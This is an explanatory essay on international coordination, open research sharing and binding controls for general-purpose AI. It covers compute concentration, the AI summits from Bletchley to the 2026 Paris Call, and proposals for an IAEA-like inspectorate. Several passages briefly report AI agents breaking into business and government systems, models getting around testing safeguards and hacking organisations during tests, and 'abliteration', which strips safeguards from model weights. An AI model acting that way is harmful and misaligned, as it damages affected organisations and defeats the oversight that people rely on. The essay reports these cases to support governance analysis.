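# International coordination and open research sharing in the governance of general-purpose AI

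## General-purpose AI and what states can coordinate or share

General-purpose AI means AI models that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, such as drafting text, writing computer code, making images or operating a computer. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, are the best-known example. A few companies in two countries build nearly all of the most capable models, but people in every country use them or feel their effects. Governments are therefore asking what they should do together about these models. Scientists and companies disagree about how much of the research, and how much of the models, should be published.

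### Models, weights and the frontier

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, distinguishes general-purpose AI from software built for a single function or domain. A program that only looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina is therefore excluded. The term covers a language model that can summarise a contract and then repair a script, as well as agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. The report also includes models that predict the structure of proteins, because biologists can adapt them to many different problems.

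A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the connections whenever the output is wrong. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers, and build a product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

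Most of that money goes into producing the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without repeating the training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through the developer's service. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached so far, so a model can stop being a frontier model when someone releases a better one.

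Safety research is work on measuring, reducing or controlling the risks of AI, as distinct from work that makes it more capable. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several regions, divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Safety and capability work sometimes overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and more useful to people who want to misuse it.

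### Who builds the models

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives figures on the concentration of AI computing power and model development. In 2025, the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions elsewhere produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so a government that wants to influence a frontier model must usually act through a company.

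The first of those figures covers only known capacity. The same 75–15 split appears in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which analyzes a dataset that the research group Epoch AI compiled from public information. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's total capacity in March 2025, though it considers the overall distribution broadly representative. It has since retired the dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because so little about China's computing infrastructure is public. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also shows China's share climbing to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falling back, but leaves open whether the rise was real or came from gaps in the data.

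Newer estimates measure either where AI computing power is located or who owns it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips that China makes itself. Ownership is more lopsided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, while all Chinese companies together own just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

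China's share is uncertain by a factor of two or three, but the United States is far ahead on every measure here. Computing power is also an imperfect guide to what a country can build. China has perhaps a tenth of the world's capacity but produced about a third of the notable models of 2025. A few places outside the two countries hold parts of the supply chain that neither can easily replace. The United Nations panel's list of suppliers with at least 80% of their markets includes ASML in Europe, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia, which manufactures the chips.

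### Why one state cannot manage this alone

A model can cause harm outside the country where it was developed. A company can serve a closed model from a data centre in one country to users in a hundred others, and anyone can copy an open-weight model to any place with an internet connection. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that AI agents have tried, sometimes successfully, to break into the computers of businesses and governments. The state where the harm occurs often has no authority over the developer. The UN panel gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Models are more likely to produce unsafe output in languages with little training data than in English, and safeguards may not suit local patterns of use. A government in the region can warn its citizens and prosecute the scammers,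 but it cannot order a developer in California to retrain the model.

Another, economic reason is that knowledge about safety benefits people who did not pay for it, which weakens everyone's reason to pay. Suppose a method for detecting hidden abilities in a model costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five states. The method would be worth $20 million to them in total, but a state that paid for it alone would lose $6 million, so each does better by waiting for another to pay. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), a study of possible global bodies, calls AI safety a public good that may be underfunded by default. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar view of exploratory safety research, which has high upfront costs and large spillovers, but leaves open how much of the remaining research is exploratory.

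The argument is weaker for research that improves a firm's own product. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), risk and safety have become a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI, which gives developers a commercial reason to work on them. It also describes incidents from the past year that market incentives were not enough to prevent, even though researchers had predicted them and had known for years how to mitigate them. Getting firms to apply research is therefore a separate problem from funding it.

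A state that restrains its own AI developers may fall behind competing states that do not, so a government that favours limits has reason to want other states to accept them too.

Not every question about AI is international. AI screening for diabetic eye disease in India helped patients because a network of clinics could treat the people it identified, and no agreement between states can supply such a network.

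### What coordination can mean

"International coordination" covers arrangements that ask very different things of a government. Roughly from the least demanding to the most, states can agree on:

- Shared definitions and measurements. If two regulators mean different things by "general-purpose AI", or test for different dangers, neither can rely on the other's findings. The UN panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions.
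- Shared evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report both give governments a common account of the science without telling them what policy to adopt.
- Exchange between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. Eleven governments have agreed that their institutes will share information and research, as The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* records. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, two of them undertake to trade information regularly on their work on safety standards.
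- Joint testing. Institutes in several countries run the same tests on the same model and compare results. This saves duplicated work, and it can expose a safeguard that holds in English and fails in Swahili.
- Incident notices. One party tells the others when a model has done something dangerous, ideally soon enough for them to act. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a non-binding declaration of late 2026, includes early warning of serious cyber incidents and of failures to control AI systems, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.
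- Joint research. Several proposals take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as their model. The version in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* would give safety researchers exceptional computing power and access to models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) sees the same attraction but warns that such a project could spread technology with harmful uses, and could give leading companies an excuse to do less safety work of their own.
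- Common rules, such as a duty to test a model before release. In September 2026, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing by companies and common standards among governments, as reported in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).
- A treaty, perhaps with an institution to oversee it. The same 22 leaders asked UN members to explore a body that could set standards, enable verification (the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement) and convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. They did not specify the thresholds.

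States need not follow this list in order. Two rivals that would never accept a common rule might still want a telephone line for incidents, as they might for military accidents. But coordination at any level is hard without shared definitions, since a duty to report "serious incidents" means little until the parties agree on what counts as one.

### What developers and governments can share

The things that people might share also differ in how much damage they could do in the wrong hands. In rising order of sensitivity, they are:

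1. Findings: papers on how models behave, why they fail and what reduces a risk.
2. Evaluation methods: the questions, procedures and software that testers use. Publication can spoil a test, because the questions may find their way into training data and a model may memorise the answers. Evaluators increasingly keep their test sets private for this reason.
3. Test results: what a particular model could do and which safeguards failed. Developers hold most of this information, and the UN panel observes that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to give them.
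4. Incident reports: accounts of what went wrong in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain incident databases. A report detailed enough to help defenders may also describe an attack that still works.
5. Training code and data: the means of making the model. With these, outsiders can check a developer's claims, and competitors can save themselves a good deal of work.
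6. Weights: the finished model. A developer cannot recall weights after release, watch how people use them or step in when someone misuses them, and further training can strip out the safeguards. For a user in another country the same facts are an attraction, since sensitive data can stay at home and no foreign company can withdraw access.

The order is only a rough guide. A paper explaining how to get a frontier model to help with a biological weapon could do far more harm than the weights of a small translation model.

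"Openness" therefore involves several decisions that a developer can make separately. For each item on the list, it can choose whether to share, with whom (the public, selected researchers or a government institute), when, and under what licence. The UN panel sorts releases into four types: proprietary models, open-weight models, open-source models that come with some of the components needed to reproduce them, and the rare cases of fully open development. It rates a developer's ability to limit misuse as almost nil for the three open types and "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models. The classification covers weights, code and data, but not what a developer reveals about testing and incidents. A closed model may come with more of that information than an open one.

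A developer can sometimes reproduce part of a closed model's ability from its outputs, without access to its weights. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows that a single release can be open in some respects but not others. Newer models have long overtaken it, but people widely described it as "open", and readers can easily check how far that was true in DeepSeek's paper and download pages.

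| Item | What DeepSeek published at release |
|---|---|
| Findings | A paper on the training method, including approaches that had not worked |
| Evaluation methods | The names of the tests, many of them public, and the main settings |
| Test results | Scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge; no results on dangerous abilities such as help with weapons |
| Incident reports | None |
| Training code and data | Neither, though it provided code for running the model |
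| Weights | All of them, under a licence that permits commercial use, modification and distillation |

DeepSeek thus released the most sensitive item on the list and held back several less sensitive ones. The missing pieces mattered to other researchers, and within days Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the training data and code. The release also did not include an answer to whether R1 could help a novice make a weapon, but a government official could have downloaded the weights and commissioned a test without DeepSeek's permission. The developer of a closed model may publish pages of safety results, but an outsider who doubts them often needs the developer's cooperation to investigate further.

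## What the AI summits agreed and who signed, 2023 to 2026

Governments have sought that cooperation from developers, and agreement among themselves about the risks, mainly at a series of international summits. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. In November 2026 France held a smaller meeting, which ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All five meetings produced non-binding declarations for states or firms to endorse. The United States and China each signed three of the five, but only two carry both signatures.

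| Text | Date | States signing | US | China | UK | Company commitments | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28, plus the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | None in the text; a separate understanding on testing | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27, plus the EU | Yes | No | Yes | 16 firms signed separate safety commitments | No |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 11 February 2025 | 58 | No | Yes | No | None | No |
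| New Delhi Declaration | 21 February 2026 | 86 at first, plus two organisations; about 90 endorsers in later counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate pledges on usage data and multilingual testing | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 9 November 2026 | 6 | No | No | No confirmed signature | 10 firms signed the Call itself | No |

### Bletchley and Seoul: severe risks

The Bletchley Declaration is mainly about frontier models. It acknowledges that they could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or because developers fail to control them, and singles out the risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It places only light duties on governments. Signatories agreed to identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them. They also agreed to adopt policies suited to the level of risk, including transparency and safety testing, though each country could choose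 its own approach. The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation* also lists a new scientific network among the commitments, but notes that the announcement gave no details of it.

All the governments at the Bletchley summit, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration. No later summit text on severe risks has had both Chinese and American support. The declaration encourages developers to explain how they will measure and reduce dangers, but no company signed it. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China reached a separate understanding with several leading developers that governments would help test new models before and after release.

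The Bletchley summit also launched what became the *International AI Safety Report*. The week before, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had called for a global expert panel to report on the state of the science. Britain asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report, and the participating governments nominated experts to advise him. Its mandate is to gather the existing evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part. An interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit, and full editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

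At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the leaders of ten states and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which treats innovation and inclusion as goals alongside safety. A day later, ministers from 27 states and the EU signed a more specific statement. It gives examples of severe risk, such as a model that meaningfully helps someone acquire a chemical or biological weapon, or one that evades human oversight. The ministers said they intended to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for such risks before the next summit. China did not sign, and the summit's documents give no reason.

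Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer whose government did not sign the ministers' statement. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the strongest promise in the summit texts, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it.

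### Paris and New Delhi: investment and access

France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the agenda changed a great deal. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France as a site for data centres, and The Logic reported that he had secured €109 billion in investment commitments, including €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield Asset Management. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a significant change of narrative from an exclusive focus on safety to the adoption of AI, though "exclusive" is an overstatement because the Seoul Declaration had already put innovation and inclusion on the same footing as safety.

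The summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Prime Minister's Office of Canada, 2025), sets six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy systems, innovation without excessive market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Safety is listed under trustworthy systems, alongside qualities such as openness and transparency. The practical steps are a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on work. The statement acknowledges the earlier summits' work on safety but does not address the thresholds ministers had promised to develop. It also leaves out military AI. *AI Action Summit* (Digital Watch, 2025) reproduces a note limiting the text to civil uses, as at the previous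 summits.

The missing thresholds are better evidence of reduced ambition than the document's title, which some analysts also cite. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, regards the choice of "statement" over "declaration" as part of a deliberate reduction in ambition. But the French version, Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), does use "declaration".

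Work on severe risks continued but took up less of the programme. The Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* places the network of AI safety institutes, Bengio's report and the Seoul company commitments in one summit track, Trust in AI. The summit also included initiatives on employment and online harassment.

The French presidency's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 states as signatories, followed by organisations including the UN, the OECD and the AI company Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) also gives 58 countries. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*, published on the day, gives 61, which may include some of the organisations. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

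The American and British complaints differed. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry and cautioned other countries against AI deals with authoritarian regimes. Washington also reportedly disliked the wording on sustainable and inclusive AI. Downing Street wanted a more substantial text. The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* reports that it found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little about harder national security questions. Downing Street denied that the American decision had influenced its own.

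Access was an even larger theme at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The declaration covers seven areas: skills, access for social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, the sharing of AI resources, and economic growth. It mentions voluntary initiatives such as a charter on spreading AI more widely and a Trusted AI Commons, which is a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It does not require any government to test a model or report an incident.

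The United States, China and Britain all signed, for the first time since Bletchley. The American delegation publicly rejected global governance of AI in the same week. By 21 February, 86 states and two organisations had signed, and later counts give about 90 endorsers. A group of developers made separate voluntary pledges to publish aggregated findings on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and settings. The second pledge is relevant to the problem of safeguards that fail outside English, but neither limits what a company may release.

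### The Paris Call: testing, alerts and developers' duties

By the autumn of 2026, severe risks were again central to the discussion. The leaders behind September's "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" wanted action because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to the Hindustan Times. Macron brought governments and developers together on 9 November, in person and by video, and the meeting ended with the Paris Call.

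The Government of the Netherlands has published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It first commits governments, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of human control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. The International Network, which links the AI safety institutes, is to help make methods and results comparable across regions.

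Developers also commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support evaluation by qualified independent testers "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These would allow them to shut down a dangerous model before its release, but not the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. In a separate passage on open weights, developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's safeguards by editing its weights, and the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

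The language on incidents is weaker. Signatories commit in general terms to information sharing and early warning systems, and they recognise the value of better arrangements for reporting serious cyber incidents and failures of control. They agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help and what it might cover. The promise to whistleblowers is firmer, with governments committing to provide confidential channels for employees to raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation.

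Another clause promises "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so it adds little in a country without such standards. Governments also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but the Call sets no deadline for these laws.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency presented the Call as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. That claim is hard to accept as it stands, because companies had already made commitments at Seoul in 2024. The Call is new in that governments and companies signed a single document setting out developers' duties, whereas at Seoul ministers and companies had separate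 texts. Hugging Face signed the 2025 Paris statement alongside governments, but that statement contained no company commitments.

Critics have focused on enforcement. The French safety group CeSIA says the Call lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents, but that they would never work without regulators to follow up on them.

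### Who has signed the Paris Call

Official copies of the Call list different signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. Google and Meta, which had signed at Seoul, had not joined when BetaKit reported on the Call.

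The Dutch government's copy, published the next day, names nine states, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also drops Sakana AI and the civil-society groups. The Dutch page seems to list the meeting's participants as signatories by mistake, although new signatures could in principle explain the longer list of states, because the Call remains open. The nine states are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the French communiqué that ABC Color reports, and at least one of them did not sign. ASCII's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reports that Japan declined to join the text. Minoru Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary, said on 10 November that Tokyo was still considering its response and did not want to prejudge any particular approach.

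That leaves only weak evidence that Britain and Sierra Leone signed. The British government's account, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), says that the prime minister joined the discussion and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, but does not mention signing. The US Treasury Secretary also took part, but the United States is on neither list. So far, the only reliable count is six states.

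The copies differ in substance too. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add "verification" to that list. Verification is among the hardest things for rival states to agree on, so a government that objected to it would have reason to care which version it endorsed, even though the added word creates no inspection system.

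### Do more states sign when a text asks less?

The New Delhi Declaration and the Paris Call seem to support the explanation that more states sign when a text demands less of them. The New Delhi Declaration, which 86 states signed in February 2026, pointed to voluntary projects. Six states signed the Paris Call, which asked for published test results, protected whistleblowers and compliance with safety standards. The Call is more demanding even where the two texts are similar. New Delhi's Trusted AI Commons collects tools for testing models, while the Call's repository is meant to hold test findings, which may embarrass a developer or its host government.

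Japan's conduct fits this explanation well. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the Paris meeting that cyberattacks and loss of control were new security challenges requiring international cooperation. She also pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 framework for advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023. Her government shared the concern and already backed voluntary rules, but it would not commit to the Call's approach.

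The earlier summits fit this pattern less well. Seoul's ministerial statement went further than Bletchley's declaration by addressing thresholds for severe risk, yet the number of states signing fell only from 28 to 27. Britain signed at Seoul but refused to sign the much less demanding Paris statement, partly because it found the text too vague. The United States also signed at Seoul and refused at Paris, but a new administration had taken office in between, and it objected to the direction of the Paris text. For both governments, the subject of a text mattered at least as much as how much it required.

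The September 2026 call for control is also hard to explain by how ambitious the text is. Mandatory testing and a possible UN institution both go beyond the Paris Call, yet the 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, none of whose countries is among the Paris Call's six. This may be because leaders give up little by calling for an institution that others would have to negotiate, whereas the Paris Call describes things that signatories will do themselves. In that case, support depends on how much signatories give up rather than how ambitious the text is, and nobody has measured what they give up across the summits.

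Attendance also distorts the totals. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from a British defence think tank, notes that the summits before Paris kept participation limited, while France modelled its summit on the UN's large environmental conferences. A small meeting cannot produce 86 signatures on the day. Looking at the share of participants who signed changes the picture considerably:

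- At Bletchley, all 28 states present signed, along with the EU.
- At Paris in 2025, people came from over 100 countries and 58 states signed, which is less than 58%. The comparison is loose, since some of those countries may have been represented only by researchers or companies.
- At the November 2026 meeting, ten governments took part if the United States is included, and six signed, or 60%.

On this measure, the demanding Paris Call did about as well as the undemanding Paris statement. The gap between 86 and six may be due as much to who was invited as to the contents. The Call had also been open for only weeks by early December.

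A state's willingness to follow the host also affects whether it signs. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that Britain and Japan were among ten states that signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on securing AI supply chains in mid-November 2026, so both were evidently willing to sign AI declarations that month. They may have preferred the subject, the lighter obligations or the American sponsorship, but we can't tell which from their signatures alone.

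The five summits differ in host, date, subject and guest list, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these factors. Nobody can tell from the signatures, either, whether a state would obey a stricter text or merely endorse it. A better test would be to offer the same governments a lighter and a stricter draft at the same time, or at least to record which clauses they asked to remove. The Paris Call may provide a rougher test. If many more states join over the coming year without any change to the text, its short first list of signatories mostly reflected a small and hurried meeting.

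### The G7, the G20 and the next summit

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, discussed AI in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. They promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The talks took place amid concern about Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find flaws in software. Macron wanted stronger international regulation, according to dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026), but the leaders promised only study and coordination. The G7's digital ministers issued their own statement, whose priorities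 include secure AI and openness, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. Under openness, the ministers mention research collaboration and broader access.

As of early December 2026, the G20, which includes both the United States and China, has yet to hold this year's leaders' summit, due in Miami later in the month. Britain takes over the G20 presidency there and wants AI at the top of its agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact", and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims. People should be able to direct AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of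 the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presented the plan on 30 November with a warning from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes the institute's view that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the Miami meeting.

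A quick agreement looks unlikely and would need the approval of both Washington and Beijing. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises reporting by Politico, predicts that Britain will avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin private talks instead. One person familiar with the British discussions suggested something close to a coalition of the willing. This might be easier to assemble but could leave out one or both of the countries that build most frontier models.

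The Manchester summit is planned for November 2027. Switzerland has offered to host the next meeting in the original series of AI summits in 2027 as well, in Geneva. Japan also wants to host a summit, but Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* gives the timing only as "an early date".

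## The case for binding international controls

A government or company that breaks any of these summit promises faces no legal penalty. Supporters of binding controls think voluntary promises are inadequate for the worst things a frontier model could do, such as helping someone start a pandemic or escaping human control. Governments have usually improved safety rules after accidents, as they did with aircraft and medicines, but that approach fails if the first accident is global and irreversible. Supporters therefore argue that the rules must be in place before an accident and cover every country that can build a dangerous model, since a pandemic would spread from countries without rules to countries with them.

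Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue that one country's rules struggle to constrain a technology whose risks cross borders, and want a global framework centred on the United Nations. Staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to the report, so the idea has some support inside China's AI industry. The report cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024 as a sign of urgency. This is weak evidence for a treaty on catastrophes because the count comes from an OECD monitor that collects news reports, so it grows with press coverage and ordinary use of AI. National law can also deal with many of the incidents. The case for a treaty rests mainly on a small class of severe risks that an incident count cannot measure.

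### Why voluntary restraint may fail

Suppose two developers in rival countries must each decide whether to hold back a new model for three months of testing. Each gets a score of 3 if both test and 1 if neither does. A developer that tests while its rival launches gets 0. The outcome then depends on what a developer gains by launching while its rival tests:

- If it gets 4, launching is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers launch and get 1, although both could have had 3. A promise to test changes nothing, but a penalty of more than 1 for launching an untested model makes testing the better choice for both.
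- If it gets only 2, perhaps because it also fears an accident, each developer prefers to test as long as it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Reliable information about the rival may then be enough, without any penalty.

Supporters of binding controls rarely say which of these situations they have in mind, but it affects whether they need an institution that provides information through inspectors or one that imposes penalties such as trade bans.

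UN Secretary-General António Guterres has warned of the first danger, a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Some developers seem to feel this pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI then joined calls in September to slow AI development. These rivals all say they want to slow down, but none stops alone, as the argument predicts. Their statements don't prove the argument, because established companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors would find expensive.

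### From red lines to an institution

In September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it at launch, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. They urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. Their examples included allowing AI systems to copy themselves without human oversight and giving them control of nuclear weapons.

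Governments can agree on prohibitions while still disagreeing about how to regulate everything else, but prohibitions need precise tests. "Helping to build a biological weapon" could mean anything from summarising a textbook to correcting a failed experiment, and a ban that does not distinguish between the two would be either useless or impossible to obey. As of December 2026, governments have not agreed on any such prohibitions.

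A year later, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, took up the idea of an institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 original signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and they raise the possibility of a UN institution for standards and verification. The Hindustan Times notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories.

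Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, describes the call as one for binding international oversight, which goes further than the call's text. The text does not mention a treaty, and it addresses the demand for mandatory tests to companies without specifying who would make the tests mandatory. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre has compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Stubb also prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because the UN is involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which relays his interview with Politico, adds that Støre would like the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency to take up the subject because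 those groups are more focused.

On 26 September, Singapore, which had signed the call, moved closer to proposing a treaty when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention, such as the UN's climate convention, is a treaty that sets out general principles and creates institutions, leaving detailed obligations to later agreements. Garekar reports that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common legal framework.

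Balakrishnan also thinks states may need a new institution. It would combine some functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, with the verification work of the IAEA, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. But he considers it too late to halt AI development, because of superpower rivalry and the money companies stand to make. He compares safeguards to brakes and traffic lights, which let people drive fast without crashing. He differs from treaty supporters who think competition is the reason states must impose a halt together.

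### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

Most countries without nuclear weapons have accepted IAEA inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declaration by measuring material, sealing containers and installing cameras. They look especially for the loss of enough material to make a bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

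An AI inspectorate could follow a similar sequence. Governments would declare their large data centres and the most expensive training runs. Inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found, and qualified testers would measure a new model's dangerous abilities before its release. If the model crossed an agreed threshold, the developer would have to add safeguards or delay the release, and the inspectorate would call member states together. This assumes that inspectors can check compliance without exposing commercial or military secrets.

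The comparison works best for hardware, because advanced AI chips, like enriched uranium, are expensive physical objects that depend on a handful of suppliers. The comparison is much weaker for finished models. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes, which is impossible with plutonium, so inspectors who arrive after a leak can control little. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the 8-kilogram figure. A model's dangerous abilities depend partly on the tools and instructions people give it, and later discoveries can reveal abilities that the original tests missed.

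The political difference may matter more. IAEA inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, although all five have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the countries furthest ahead, the United States and China, and either could veto Security Council sanctions against itself.

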